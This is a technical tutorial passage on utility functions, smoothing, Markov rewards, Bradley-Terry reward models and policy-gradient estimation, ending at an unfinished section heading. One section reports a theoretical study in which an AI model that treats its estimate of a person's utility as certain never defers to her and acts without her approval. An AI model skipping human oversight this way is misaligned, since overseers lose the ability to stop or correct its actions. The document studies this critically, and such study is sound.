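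We can't relabel her utility this way if she also faces gambles, because her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is unique except for its zero and unit. An even chance of 40,000 or 60,000 before tax leaves her 39,000 on average, while a certain 50,000 leaves her 40,000. She prefers the certain income, but the relabelled utility would imply that she is indifferent.

Some kinks survive relabelling even when every outcome is certain. Suppose the owners think a patch is only as good as the lower of its two scores, so $u(x,y) = \min(x,y)$. The indifference curves, which join equally good patches, are L-shaped with a corner at $x = y$. Any other utility for this ranking has the form $v(x,y) = f(\min(x,y))$ with $f$ strictly increasing. If $v$ were differentiable, then:

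1. At $(t,t)$, raising $x$ alone leaves the minimum where it was, so the derivative of $v$ with respect to $x$ is 0. The same goes for $y$.
2. The slope of a differentiable function along the diagonal is the sum of these two derivatives, so it is also 0.
3. On the diagonal $v(t,t) = f(t)$, so $f'(t) = 0$ for every $t$. That makes $f$ constant, but it has to be strictly increasing.

One can look for such corners in an agent's preferences by asking for its exchange rates in both directions. Diasakos and Gerasimou (2022), in *Preference Conditions for Invertible Demand Functions*, use the utility $x^{2/3}y^{1/3}$ when $x \le y$ and $x^{1/3}y^{2/3}$ otherwise. For small trades at $(1,1)$, an agent with this utility wants about two units of $y$ for each unit of $x$ it loses, but gives up only about half a unit of $y$ for each unit of $x$ it gains. On a smooth indifference curve, the two rates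 would agree. The minimum of speed and readability is the extreme case, because at $(1,1)$ no amount of extra readability makes up for lost speed, and extra speed alone adds no utility.

### Debreu's condition for a differentiable utility

Smooth indifference curves are necessary for a useful derivative but not quite sufficient. In *Smooth Preferences* (1972), Debreu put the condition on the set of all pairs of equally good outcomes. If each outcome is two scores, a pair is four numbers, and the equally good pairs form a three-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space. The preferences are smooth if this surface has no corners or creases. As Diasakos and Gerasimou state the theorem, preferences for which more of everything is better are smooth of order $r$ if and only if they have a utility with $r$ continuous derivatives.

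Another of their examples shows that the theorem also requires the gradient of that utility to be non-zero everywhere. Every indifference curve in the example is smooth, and so is the utility on either side of the curve $xy = e$ (with $e \approx 2.718$). When we cross that curve towards better outcomes, the gradient keeps its direction but its length is divided by $\ln x$. The length halves where $x = e^2$ and falls to a third where $x = e^3$. Relabelling the utility above the curve multiplies the gradient by the same number all along the curve, so it can't remove the jump at both points.

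Diasakos and Gerasimou conclude that no utility for these preferences is differentiable on that curve, but their argument assumes that the relabelling has a non-zero slope there. The utility $u$ equals 1 on the curve. Relabelling it as $(u-1)^3$ preserves the preferences and gives a continuously differentiable utility, because the gradient is then zero all along the curve. This derivative is of little use, since it gives no direction of improvement there even though better outcomes lie right next to the curve. Anyone who claims that an agent's utility is differentiable should therefore also say whether its gradient is zero anywhere below the best outcome.

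An agent can respond predictably to prices even if its utility function isn't differentiable. Diasakos and Gerasimou prove that smooth indifference curves are enough to make a consumer's purchases vary continuously with prices, provided she always wants more and prefers mixtures to extremes. Rockafellar shows, under similar assumptions, that well-defined local trade-offs exist even when no utility function representing the agent's preferences is differentiable everywhere.

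Debreu (1983) explains in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* that when demand is differentiable, almost every economy has equilibria that are isolated from one another and shift only slightly when the data contain small errors. He calls differentiability "essentially unavoidable" for this result. That gives theorists a reason to assume it, but it is not evidence that any particular agent satisfies it.

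### Expected utility and its derivatives

As in the two-outcome case, expected utility, $\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$, is linear in the probabilities for any $u$, so it is also differentiable in them. For the web service with the 100 ms limit, $u$ is a step function, but each percentage point of probability moved from 101 ms to 99 ms adds 0.01 to expected utility.

Expected utility may not be differentiable with respect to the outcomes themselves. If the service always takes exactly 100 ms, slowing it by a thousandth of a millisecond drops expected utility from 1 to 0.

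Experiments show that people systematically violate the independence axiom, which expected utility depends on. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people prefer a certain prize to a slightly riskier and larger one, but switch when the experimenter dilutes both options with the same chance of winning nothing. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that most of the theory survives without the axiom if preferences over lotteries are smooth. Suppose a function $V$ scores lotteries, and $V$ need not be linear in the probabilities. If $V$ is smooth, then at each lottery $P$ there is a local utility function $U(x;P)$ such that for lotteries $P^*$ near $P$,

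$$V(P^*) - V(P) \approx \sum_x \big(P^*(x) - P(x)\big)\,U(x;P),$$

with an error that shrinks faster than the distance between the lotteries. Near $P$, the agent behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser with utility $U(\cdot\,;P)$.

The agent that scores gambles by mean minus variance, which violates independence, makes a good test. If $\mu$ is the mean of $P$, differentiating the score with respect to the probability of $x$ gives

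$$U(x;P) = (1+2\mu)\,x - x^2.$$

An even chance of 0 or 1 has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so its score is 0.25. The local utility there is $2x - x^2$, which is 0 at outcome 0 and 1 at outcome 1. If we move one percentage point of probability from 0 to 1, the predicted gain is 0.01 and the true gain is 0.0101. If we instead move all 50 points, so that outcome 1 is certain, the predicted gain is 0.5 and the true gain is 0.75.

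Local utility fails for large changes because it varies from lottery to lottery. When the outcome is certain to be 1, it is $3x - x^2$ instead of $2x - x^2$. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, makes the general point that local utility can change when risk changes a lot. An evaluator who tests an agent only on small variations of one gamble could fit a utility very closely and still predict the agent's choices badly on other gambles.

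If we know the local utility at every lottery, however, we can draw conclusions about large changes. Machina shows in the later paper that the agent always accepts a shift of probability from a lower payoff to a higher one if and only if every local utility is non-decreasing in the payoff. Mean minus variance fails this test. When the agent is sure to get 0, the local utility is $x - x^2$, which is $-90$ at a payoff of 10. The agent turns down a free 10% chance of winning 10 because that gamble has mean 1 and variance 9, and so scores $-8$.

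For Machina's kind of smoothness, the distance between two lotteries on money is the area between their cumulative distribution curves. A slight shift in a payoff is then a small change, so expected utility with a kinked but continuous $u$ usually qualifies as smooth, while expected utility with a step function doesn't. Rank-dependent alternatives to expected utility, which weight each payoff according to its rank in the lottery, don't qualify either, because they have kinks in the payoffs at every lottery.

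### Replacing a utility with a smooth one

An engineer who wants derivatives can replace the minimum of $n$ scores with the soft minimum,

$$m_\beta(x_1,\dots,x_n) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta x_i},$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $\beta > 0$ sets the sharpness. Let $m$ be the lowest score. One term of the sum is $e^{-\beta m}$ and no term is larger, so the sum lies between $e^{-\beta m}$ and $n\,e^{-\beta m}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $-\beta$ gives

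$$m - \frac{\log n}{\beta} \ \le\ m_\beta \ \le\ m.$$

| Scores | Minimum | Soft minimum, $\beta = 10$ | Soft minimum, $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4307 | 0.4931 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4687 | 0.5000 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4982 | 0.5000 |

The error is largest when the scores tie, where it equals $\log 2/\beta$, or 0.0693 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.0069 for $\beta = 100$. The derivative with respect to each score is that score's share of the sum. With scores of 0.5 and 0.6 and $\beta = 10$, the derivative is 0.73 for the lower score and 0.27 for the higher one, whereas the true minimum has derivatives of 1 and 0.

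A sharper soft minimum is more accurate but harder to maximize by gradient ascent. Its gradient is Lipschitz with constant $\beta/2$, so if we run gradient ascent directly on the scores, the usual guarantee of improvement covers only step sizes up to $2/\beta$. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore reduces the largest guaranteed step by the same factor.

The error bound also holds for gambles, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest error. An agent that maximises the expected soft minimum therefore falls short of the best achievable expected minimum by at most $\log n/\beta$.

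Even so, the agent may rank some patches differently from how their owners would. By the minimum, $(0.5, 0.5)$ is better than $(0.49, 1)$. The soft minimum with $\beta = 10$ reverses this order, giving them 0.431 and 0.489. Raising $\beta$ to 100 restores the correct order. A reversal is impossible when the two minima differ by more than $\log n/\beta$. If the scores come in steps of 0.01, any $\beta$ above 69.3 preserves every strict ranking of two-score patches, but the soft minimum still breaks ties that the owners intended.

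The soft minimum doesn't give the lower score strict priority, as the minimum does. Under the minimum, no gain in the higher score makes up for a loss in the lower one. A differentiable utility with a positive slope in every score has a finite exchange rate between scores at every point, so with a large enough $\beta$ the gain needed to offset a small loss in the lower score can be very large, but it is still finite.

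Jumps are harder to smooth than kinks. The usual replacement for the 100 ms limit is a logistic curve,

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(t-100)}}.$$

With $k = 1$, the curve gives 0.73 at 99 ms, 0.5 at 100 ms and 0.27 at 101 ms. Raising $k$ narrows the range of times where the curve is far from the step, but the largest error stays at 0.5, because an answer at exactly 100 ms should score 1 but scores 0.5 for every $k$. No continuous curve has a smaller maximum error. To stay within 0.4 of the step, for example, a curve would have to be at least 0.6 at 100 ms and at most 0.4 immediately afterwards, which requires a jump.

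The logistic curve therefore doesn't preserve the exact threshold. Suppose the agent's utility also includes a small term for running costs. Under the step function, going from 100 to 100.1 ms lowers the agent's utility by a full unit. Under the logistic curve with $k = 1$, it lowers utility by only about 0.025, which a modest saving on servers can offset.

### Unlimited futures and optimal policies

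An agent that acts forever may have no best policy if its utility is discontinuous. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this for a generalisation of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers an enormous class of possible environments, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, so theorists use it to study what an ideal agent would do. Wyeth and Hutter replace its total reward with any continuous utility of the whole, possibly infinite history of actions and observations.

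Two histories count as close if they agree for many steps from the start. A utility is continuous at a history if the highest and lowest utilities still possible after its first $n$ steps both approach the utility of that history as $n$ grows. In that case, events after a late enough step barely change the utility.

In their example of a discontinuous utility, the agent has a single button. The first press, at step $t$, gives an undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$, and nothing else gives any reward. Pressing one step later always gives more (0.9 at step 10, about 0.909 at step 11), but never pressing gives 0, so no policy is optimal. The utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses, because that history is worth 0 while waiting arbitrarily long and then pressing is worth almost 1.

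Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy always exists when the utility is continuous. The agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so any infinite list of policies has a sublist whose members agree on more and more of the early steps and settle towards a limiting policy. If we start with policies whose expected utilities approach the best possible value, continuity ensures that the limiting policy attains it. In the button example, the policies "press at step $t$" have values approaching 1, but they settle towards "never press", which has value 0.

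Discounting restores continuity by making late rewards count for little. If we multiply the reward at step $t$ by $0.9^t$, pressing is worth 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the agent should press at step 4. A fixed deadline also restores continuity, because every utility is continuous when there are finitely many possible histories. The best policy is then to press at the last step.

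Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist but not necessary, as a permanent prohibition can show. Suppose the button deletes the customer records, and the utility is 1 if the agent never presses it and 0 if it ever does. This utility is also discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses, since a single press, however late, would lower it from 1 to 0. Yet there is clearly an optimal policy, which is never to press.

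An agent can still do well when no optimal policy exists. In the original button example, an agent that accepts anything within 0.01 of the upper limit can press at step 100 and collect 0.99. An agent that waits at every step where waiting would be better never presses, so it gets nothing.

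## Turning preferences into a reward that can be trained on

Even when a numerical utility represents the designers' preferences, a training algorithm can't use it directly. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms take a reward for each step, whereas the designers care about whole histories. The designers also need a source for the numbers, and for much of what language models write, that source is people who say which of two outputs they prefer.

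### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms nearly imply this. Applied to whole histories, they give a utility $u(h)$. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that we can then define the reward for step $t$ after history $h$ as $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the change in utility that the step brings. These rewards add up to the right total, but computing one may require a complete memory of the past, whereas most algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

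For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for "step $t$, followed by $A$". For each step $t$ there must be a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}B \ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}A.$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $t$ is an hour's wait, $A$ is a good history and $B$ is a bad one. Both sides are then fair coin flips between $A$ and $B$, with the wait before $A$ on one side and before $B$ on the other. Under the axiom, the agent doesn't care which history the wait comes before.

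In terms of utilities, the axiom says that $u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. If we let $B$ be the empty history and give it utility 0, this becomes

$$u(t\cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma\,u(A).$$

So $u(t)$ is the reward for the step, and applying the same argument to each later step shows that the history's utility is a discounted sum of these rewards.

Aversion to risk breaks this axiom. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider someone who prefers a sure 5 units of reward to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. The square root of the total is a utility that fits this preference, giving 2.24 for the sure thing and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. But the first unit then adds 1 to utility and the sixth adds only 0.21, so the reward for collecting a unit depends on how many the agent already has. Skalse and Abate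 prove that no Markov reward can reproduce a transformation like this one, because the only transformations possible are shifting the zero point and rescaling the unit.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from the more intuitive axiom that the past never changes how the agent ranks futures from its current state. This gives $u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$, where the multiplier $m(t)$ can be any positive number, including one above 1 if a step makes everything after it matter more. A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom. The square-root agent violates even the weaker axiom, because once it has 100 units it would take the gamble it refused at the start (10.27 against 10.25).

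### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two situations and two actions in each. To make this concrete, suppose an agent looks after a server and can restart it at noon and at midnight. The owners are equally happy with a restart at noon only, at midnight only, or not at all, but two restarts in a day are unacceptable. If "noon only" and "not at all" are to have the same value, restarting at noon must earn exactly what leaving the server alone earns. The same goes for midnight. Restarting at both times then also earns the same, so any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal makes the unacceptable one optimal too.

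We can fix this in two ways. The first is to subtract 1 from the reward for every restart. This ranks all three acceptable policies above the bad one, but an agent that maximises this reward never restarts the server, which the owners didn't ask for. The second is to include "already restarted today" in the description of the situation and penalise only the second restart. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that preferences extended over time, such as wanting to keep a promise, generally need this kind of careful engineering. For a language model, the situation is usually all the text so far, which already contains much of the necessary history.

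More memory doesn't help with objectives that combine several averages in a non-linear way. Suppose an agent makes one decision per request, working carefully with probability $p$ and quickly otherwise. Careful work scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed, and quick work the reverse, so the expected scores are $p$ and $1-p$. If the owners want the lower of these two averages to be as high as possible, the best policy is $p = 0.5$. If they want average safety of at least 0.7 and then as much speed as possible, it is $p = 0.7$. But a reward of $r_1$ for careful work and $r_2$ for quick work has the expected value

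$$p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2,$$

which is a straight line in $p$. It is highest at 0 or 1, or else the same everywhere. Skalse and Abate prove the general version: if any Markov reward ranks policies as such a combined objective does, then a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. This rules out worst-case scores, thresholds and strict priorities, except in degenerate cases.

Some instructions, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", concern what the agent could have done as well as what it did. Two robots can take the same path through a building, but if a door locks behind one of them, only that robot breaks the instruction. A designer could penalise entering rooms with no way back, but the list of those rooms would have to change whenever a changed lock affected which rooms had a way back.

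How serious these results are depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, some Markov reward always works, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This is a good reason to care about more than the optimum, but it doesn't quite justify requiring a correct ranking of all policies, since misranking policies that training never reaches does no harm. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

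### From comparisons to a smooth score

When nobody can write the reward down, engineers fit a reward model. People see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one, and a network learns to give each output $x$ a score $s(x)$ that predicts their choices. The usual starting point is the Boltzmann model of choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two options,

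$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s(x)}}{e^{s(x)} + e^{s(y)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x)-s(y))}} = \sigma\big(s(x)-s(y)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. We get the same formula if we assume that a person adds random noise to each score and picks the option with the higher total. The noise must be independent for each score and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison in which the person chose $x$, it minimises

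$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(s(x)-s(y)\big).$$

The person's answer is yes or no, but it only determines which output comes first in the formula. The loss is a smooth function of the two scores, which are differentiable functions of the network's parameters.

| Score gap, $s(x)-s(y)$ | Predicted share choosing $x$ | Loss if the person chose $x$ | Loss if the person chose $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
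| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When the reward gap between $x$ and $y$ is 1, each person who chose $x$ pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27 (the slope of the loss), and each person who chose $y$ pushes it down with a force of 0.73. If 73% of people choose $x$, the total forces cancel and the gap stays at 1.

The loss is smooth because we assume that people choose noisily. For a perfectly consistent person, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a likelihood that is 1 when the scores rank the pair as the person did and 0 otherwise. This is a step function of the scores, with no slope for gradient-based training to follow. Assuming noise in the choices smooths the step, so we can't infer anything about the preferences from the smoothness of the loss, or from that of $J$.

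### What the fitted score misrepresents

Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. To match these proportions, the model would have to score each answer $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ above the next one in the cycle, but the three gaps must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, as it would if the annotators had no preferences.

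Thresholds cause a different kind of error. Suppose everyone judges web services only by whether they meet the 100 ms limit, and tosses a coin between two services on the same side of it. No finite gap in scores predicts a unanimous choice, so the loss keeps falling as training pushes the two groups' scores further apart. The height of the learned step therefore depends on when the engineers stop training or how heavily they penalise large parameters. A score that is continuous in response time will also favour some services over slightly slower ones on the same side of the limit, such as 98 ms over 99 ms or 101 ms over 102 ms, even though nobody has a preference between them.

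The score also does not separate how many people prefer something from how strongly they prefer it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which the existing option has a utility of 0 for everyone, 70% of users mildly prefer a new option, with a utility of 1, and 30% strongly oppose it, with a utility of $-M$. For $M = 10$, the average utility of the new option is $-2.3$. If each group chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, about 51% of all choices still favour the new option (73% of the first group and almost nobody in the second), so its fitted score is slightly positive. Increasing $M$ lowers the average utility further but hardly changes the score.

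Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the logarithmic loss with one that only counts how often the scores disagree with people's choices. They simulated a population of language-model users with "digital twins" calibrated to real people, and compared the direction of the fitted utility with that of the true average. The new loss reduced the angle between them from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. These gains come from a simulation, and 41 degrees is still a large error. The method's guarantee also assumes that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Their 70–30 example violates this assumption. In that example, 51% of the choices favour the new option, so the new loss also picks the wrong option. The count of disagreements is also a step function of the scores, so gradient training needs a smooth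 substitute.

### Forced choices between incomparable options

Most comparison data come from annotators who must pick one of two outputs. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) observes that any reward function assumes complete preferences, which rules out values that people can't put on a common scale, such as happiness and justice. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

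Benavoli and colleagues model how such people choose when they must choose anyway. Each person has two utilities, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and makes each choice using the combination $w\nu_1 + (1-w)\nu_2$, where the weight $w$ varies from one choice to the next around some average. To a learner, the choices look like those of someone with a single utility (the one with the average weight) who makes random mistakes. These apparent mistakes are more frequent when the two utilities rank the options in opposite orders.

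The two patches from earlier have speed and readability scores of $(0.95, 0.2)$ for the improved X and $(0.3, 0.8)$ for Y. The owner chooses X whenever her weight on speed is above 0.48. If that weight averages 0.5 and varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks X about 58% of the time. She isn't making mistakes in the ordinary sense, because she always chooses a third patch over X if it beats X on both criteria. A Bradley-Terry model fits the 58% with a score gap of about 0.3 and some noise, so it represents her as having a slight preference for X that she doesn't have.

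Benavoli and colleagues connect this to human oversight. In their game, an AI assistant can carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to a person, who allows or stops the action. If the assistant is certain of her utility and believes she chooses noisily, deferring is never its best option, because she might stop an action it has already judged to be better. An assistant that has learned from forced choices without estimating its uncertainty treats its estimate as certain, so it would go ahead with X because asking appears to carry a 42% risk of getting the worse patch. In 1,000 simulated games, an assistant that used only a single best estimate of the utility never deferred, whereas assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

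They conclude from this that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start", but the theorem supports a narrower claim. It assumes a particular account of how people resolve hard choices (though they argue that other accounts behave similarly) and an assistant that decides whether to defer by maximising expected utility. The experiments use simulated people and small statistical models. If the owners would accept their average weight as a fair compromise, it is not a mistake for a learner to recover it. We can't tell from the data whether they would, because annotators choose at random both when they find two outputs equally good and when they can't compare them.

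### Alternatives to a single score

A general preference model avoids the problem with cycles because its network takes both outputs at once and predicts $P(x \succ y)$ directly. It can therefore represent "A over B, B over C, C over A" without contradiction. However, it doesn't give engineers a ranking. Comparing 100 outputs with one another involves 4,950 pairs, whereas a reward model needs only 100 scores, and there may be no output that beats all the others.

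Game-theoretic training on pairwise preferences, which Aouad and colleagues mention among the proposed remedies for reward models, gives such a model something to optimise. Two policies each produce an output, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its output:

$$V(\pi, \pi') = \sum_{x,y} \pi(x)\,\pi'(y)\,P(x \succ y).$$

The aim is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. With finitely many outputs, such a policy always exists. In the circular example, it answers A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that always answers A would lose two times out of three to one that always answers C.

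This payoff is differentiable in the probabilities of both policies, but training no longer maximizes a fixed objective. If both players follow their own gradients, more A favours C, more C favours B, and more B favours A, so the policies can cycle around the solution without converging. Engineers have to damp this cycling, and they also have to sample from an opponent. The game also doesn't recover how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the 70–30 example, the new option wins 51% of comparisons, so the solution is to produce it every time.

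With a vector of rewards, the model learns several scores and counts one output as better only if every score agrees. Benavoli and colleagues let a simulated person answer "both" when two options were incomparable, and from 100 such choices among 60 options their model recovered two utilities, up to relabellings that preserve the choices. In their theory, allowing this answer also removes the problem with oversight, because deferring is never worse than acting alone when the person is rational. But several utilities are harder to estimate than one, and Benavoli and colleagues expect the extra uncertainty to make the assistant defer more often. Someone also has to decide what the agent should do when the scores conflict. A fixed weighted sum brings back the arbitrary trade-off of a single utility, and Skalse and Abate's result implies that any other rule generally cannot be expressed as a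 Markov reward.

Every representation seems to have such costs. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including logical formulas and rewards with a built-in memory. They argue that none of them is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Tan and colleagues add that reward functions are appealing partly because they are compact. A complete list of comparisons could express any preferences, but it would give almost no guidance in a new situation.

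### Pass-or-fail rewards from automatic checkers

For code and mathematics, engineers can often do without a model of people's preferences. A program runs the test suite, as for the coding agent, or compares the final answer with a known one, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This reward represents a threshold exactly, and no annotator has to choose between incomparable answers. But it works only for tasks whose success a program can check. A learned score can rank essays, or two patches that both pass the tests, though it reproduces all the distortions in the comparisons it was trained on.

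In the usual set-up, the reward model has to be differentiable so that engineers can fit it to the comparisons. During policy training, though, its scores are constants in $J(\theta)$, just like the checker's 1 or 0. Replacing a checker with a learned score therefore doesn't make $J$ any smoother, although the score does distinguish between attempts that would all fail the check.

But the two rewards can lead an agent to take very different risks. The owners of the coding agent described earlier think an honest admission of failure is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of a working fix and a 60% chance of a broken patch. If 88% of annotators prefer a fix to an admission and 73% prefer an admission to a broken patch, the fitted scores are 3 for a fix, 1 for an admission and 0 for a broken patch. An agent that maximises the expected score attempts the fix whenever $3q > 1$, where $q$ is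 its chance of success.

| Objective | Working fix | Honest admission | Broken patch | Attempts the fix if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' utility | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 40% |
| Learned score | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Checker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The learned score comes closer to the owners' utility here, but partly by luck. The gaps between its scores measure how often annotators agree about finished outputs, but policy training uses them as if they measured how good each output is in a gamble. If annotators had agreed more strongly that an admission beats a broken patch, the agent would have become more cautious, even if the owners' attitude to risk had stayed the same. A designer using the checker could correct the problem directly by giving an honest admission a reward of 0.4. To find that number, the designer would have to ask the owners about gambles, because comparisons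 between finished outputs don't include them.

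## Estimating a gradient when the choices are discrete

We can calculate the coding agent's gradient exactly because we know that method A succeeds 80% of the time and method B 30%. Its training objective is $J(\theta) = 0.3 + 0.5\,p$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ is the probability of picking A. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so the slope of $J$ is $0.5\,p(1-p)$. At $\theta = 0$, the agent picks A half the time, $J$ is 0.55 and the slope is 0.125. One step of gradient ascent with step size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.125, which raises $p$ to about 0.531 and $J$ to about 0.566.

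If the agent instead always uses the method with the higher score, where A scores $\theta$ and B scores 0, $J$ jumps at $\theta = 0$, as described earlier, and has a slope of zero everywhere else. An agent that starts at $\theta = -1$ therefore stays there however long it trains, although A is much better. With the random choice, the slope at $\theta = -1$ is 0.098, so training moves the agent towards A.

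Randomising the choice smooths the training objective but also changes its value. At $\theta = 2$ the randomised agent averages 0.74, because it still uses B 12% of the time, while an agent that always takes the higher-scored method gets 0.8.

This trade-off also appears with continuous actions, where the policy adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each action. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand. It learned when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.5, but failed at 0.005, which smoothed the objective too little, and at 5, which smoothed it too much. They also started training a simulated quadrotor from its optimal policy, which needs equal thrust from both propellers. Performance collapsed after one round of training and never recovered, because averaging over noisy actions had removed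 the narrow peak in the objective at that policy.

### The score-function estimator

Engineers don't know the success rates of a real agent's methods, and they can't add up the rewards of every possible attempt. They can only run some attempts and see what reward each one gets. The score-function estimator turns those rewards into an estimate of the gradient. Its derivation takes three steps:

1. Differentiate the sum $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,r(\tau)$. The rewards are constants, so $\nabla J = \sum_\tau r(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau)$.
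2. This isn't yet an average over attempts, because $\nabla P_\theta(\tau)$ isn't a probability. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$.
3. Substituting gives
$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\,\big].$$

Statisticians call $\nabla \log P_\theta$ the score function, which is unrelated to a reward model's score. The estimator is also called REINFORCE or the log-derivative trick (*Pathwise Derivatives Beyond the Reparameterization Trick*, 2018). To use it, engineers sample attempts, multiply each attempt's reward by its score function, and average the results.

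For the coding agent, the score function is $1-p$ after choosing A and $-p$ after choosing B. At $\theta = 0$ these are 0.5 and $-0.5$, and the average is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.3 \times (-0.5) = 0.2 - 0.075 = 0.125,$$

which matches the exact slope.

The estimator differentiates only the policy's log-probabilities, not the reward or the environment. The probability of an attempt is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain $\theta$. The compiler and the test suite can therefore be black boxes.

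A language model makes one such random choice per token. It computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the model samples a token that had probability 0.2, the score function is $+0.8$ for that token's logit and, for every other logit, minus the corresponding token's probability. A successful attempt therefore makes every token in it more likely, including tokens that did not contribute to the success. The changes due to those tokens cancel only on average over many attempts.

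### Variance and baselines

A single estimate for the coding agent is $+0.5$ if A passes the tests, $-0.5$ if B passes them and 0 after any failure. These estimates average 0.125, which is the true slope, but their standard deviation is 0.35. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the slope would take 780 attempts.

Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from the reward reduces this variance. The estimate becomes $(r-b)\,\nabla\log P_\theta$. Its average doesn't change, because the score function itself averages to zero (here $0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5$). *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) classes baselines as control variates, which are quantities with a known average that one subtracts to cancel noise. The best constant, which *Collective is different* (2025) derives in a few lines, is

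$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|\nabla\log P_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log P_\theta\|^2\big]}.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the squared score function is 0.25 for both methods, so $b^*$ is the average reward, 0.55. With this baseline a failure becomes informative, since a failure with A lowers $p$ and a failure with B raises it. The variance falls from 0.122 to 0.046, so 296 attempts now give the accuracy that had previously taken 780. If A always earned 0.8 and B always earned 0.3, every estimate would be 0.125 and the variance would be zero.

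The average reward isn't always a good baseline. At $\theta = 2$ it is 0.74, but the best constant is 0.36, because the rare choice of B has by far the larger score function. A baseline of 0.74 gives a variance of 0.0366, slightly worse than using no baseline (0.0350), while 0.36 gives 0.0214. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) shows that the gap can be arbitrarily large in special cases, but finds that the expected reward from the current situation usually does about as well as the optimal baseline.

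### Group-relative methods for language models

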